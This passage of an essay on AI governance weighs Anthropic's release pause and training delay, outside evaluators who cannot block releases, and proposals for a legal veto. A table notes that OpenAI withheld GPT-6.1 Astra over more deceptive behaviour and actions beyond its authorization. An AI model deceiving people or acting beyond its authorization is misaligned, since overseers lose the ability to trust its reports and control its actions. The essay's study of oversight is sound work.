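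Anthropic announced two measures, for different reasons. It paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* attributes the pause to safeguards that weren't strong enough to prevent misuse. Anthropic also moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said that no particular incident or concern had prompted this delay. The company would use the time to improve security and alignment, and would reassign more than 100 technical employees to that work.

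| Decision | Stated reason | What it tells outsiders about a particular model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra with restrictions | It judged its safeguards sufficient for a model at Critical | The model is dangerous without them |
| OpenAI refuses GPT-6.1 Astra | More deceptive behaviour, and actions beyond its authorization | The model fell short on these two points |
| Anthropic pauses general release | Safeguards against misuse not strong enough | Little, because the pause covers all new advanced models |
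| Anthropic delays training | A higher standard of safety, with no specific trigger | Nothing, because the model doesn't exist yet |

During a general pause, every new model gets the same verdict, so the pause separates sound models from unsound ones no better than a reviewer who always refuses. It may still be evidence of the company's priorities. According to Amodei, US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company is three months ahead, a six-week delay uses up nearly half its lead, which a company that cared only about winning would be reluctant to give up.

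Critics who expected nothing that would interfere with Anthropic's business should therefore think better of it, though only a little, because most of the evidence of cost comes from Anthropic. Amodei described the delays in launching models as costly, but Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's movement in a newly listed share, not adjusted for the rest of the market, proves very little, though it doesn't look as though investors penalized the company heavily.

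Caution can also help a company commercially. Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that rival companies become more interested in a practice once they have lost candidates over it. He sees this as a way to raise standards across the industry, and it may well be. But if caution attracts good staff, a company might also delay a model for business reasons, and outsiders would find it hard to distinguish that from a delay for safety.

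Anthropic's January decision on whether to start training may be more informative than the November decision. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. If Anthropic publishes what it needs to achieve and then checks whether it has done so, the decision to start training will carry information. If training would start in January whatever happened, the delay only changed the schedule.

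### Outsiders who can refuse

Most outsiders who examine AI models can't stop a release. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models that developers share with it, but it does not license them. Anthropic has begun working with *embedded evaluators*, people from other organisations who have much the same access to the company as an employee. Its policy also provides for external reviewers, who comment publicly on its risk assessments and may say where they disagree.

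| Outsider | What it can do | Whether it can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Test models that developers share | No |
| Embedded evaluators | Observe the company from inside and report | No |
| Anthropic's external reviewers | Criticise a risk assessment in public | No |
| European Commission | Restrict a model's access to the EU market | Yes, within the EU |
| A court | Order a developer to stop | Yes, if someone sues and wins |

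Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the EU's AI Act to keep a general-purpose model off the EU market, though not off markets elsewhere. Developers don't need the Commission's approval before they release a model, so a release goes ahead unless the Commission intervenes. The accident inquiries suggest that this default matters a great deal.

In the United States, the obstacles are weaker. Several leading companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with President Trump to police themselves. Illinois has an AI audit law. An audit can make a developer show its work to somebody else, but it amounts to a veto only if the developer must pass it before releasing anything. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight, according to Engadget. A judge could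 impose that ban only because the state had brought a case.

### Why an evaluator without a veto can still be useful

An evaluator doesn't need a veto to provide information. Observers can learn more from a detailed report than from a yes or no, as they did from the bank stress tests. Customers can use such a report to choose between products, governments can use it to decide whether to intervene, and employees can cite it in arguments with their managers.

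For example, Anthropic invited researchers from the evaluation group METR to look at internal data and interview staff. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that help from AI was much of the reason. Amodei announced the delay weeks later. He had been calling for a slower pace since September, so METR may not have changed his mind, but everyone else could use its estimate to judge whether his worry was reasonable.

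An evaluator without a veto may find it easier to be frank. A refusal can cost a developer billions of dollars, so a reviewer who can refuse will come under intense pressure to approve. A critical paragraph in a report costs the developer less, and the people who write it don't have to defend it as the sole reason a launch is delayed.

An accurate report may change nothing. Suppose a company gains 10 from releasing a model that will do 50 in harm, mostly to people who aren't its customers. The company bears a tenth of the harm, or 5, through lawsuits and lost reputation. An evaluator discovers the danger and publishes it, but the company still comes out 5 ahead by releasing the model, so it does. The report was fully informative but didn't change the decision of the only people who could act on it. If publication raised the company's share of the harm above a fifth, the company would hold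 the model back, and the evaluator would have much the same effect as a reviewer with a veto.

An evaluator's position matters as much as its expertise. Under Anthropic's policy, external reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, and the trust must approve the choice of reviewer. These terms are better than those of the auditors in Gujarat before the experiment, whom the factories chose and paid directly. However, Anthropic has to arrange a full review only if the trust asks for one, or if its assessment of a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research leaves out important information. The company asks for comments within 30 days of sending the assessment, and has said only that it will try to have the review finished before the board and the trust consider the matter. A review that arrives after the release can't prevent it, though it can still inform the public.

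Experts who welcomed OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra mostly didn't want to rely on such decisions. Barez told the Science Media Centre that these choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis, who works on AI in health at the University of Sheffield, called for clear, government-led regulation with enforceable boundaries.

### Proposals for an outside veto

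Some developers agree, at least in their public statements. In its policy, Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe, and which arguments are good enough. In June 2026 its CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should have the legal power to block dangerous releases (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). His November essay proposes a law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and limit the use of AI to improve itself. The law would also block the training or release of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security.

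Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules that would protect its own dominance. The suspicion is reasonable, since a large company can afford tests that a small one can't, but it doesn't show that the rules would be bad for everybody else. An outside veto would also solve the problem Anthropic cited when it dropped its pledge to pause. If a regulator held back every company's unsafe models, no company would lose customers to a less careful rival, at least within the regulator's territory.

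The regulator would have to decide how good the safeguards must be, which OpenAI's framework leaves open. It would also need its own access to the models. If it saw only the test results that developers chose to submit, it would be in the same position as the judges who approved the wiretap applications on Carter Page, and its power to refuse wouldn't help it notice what the developers had left out.
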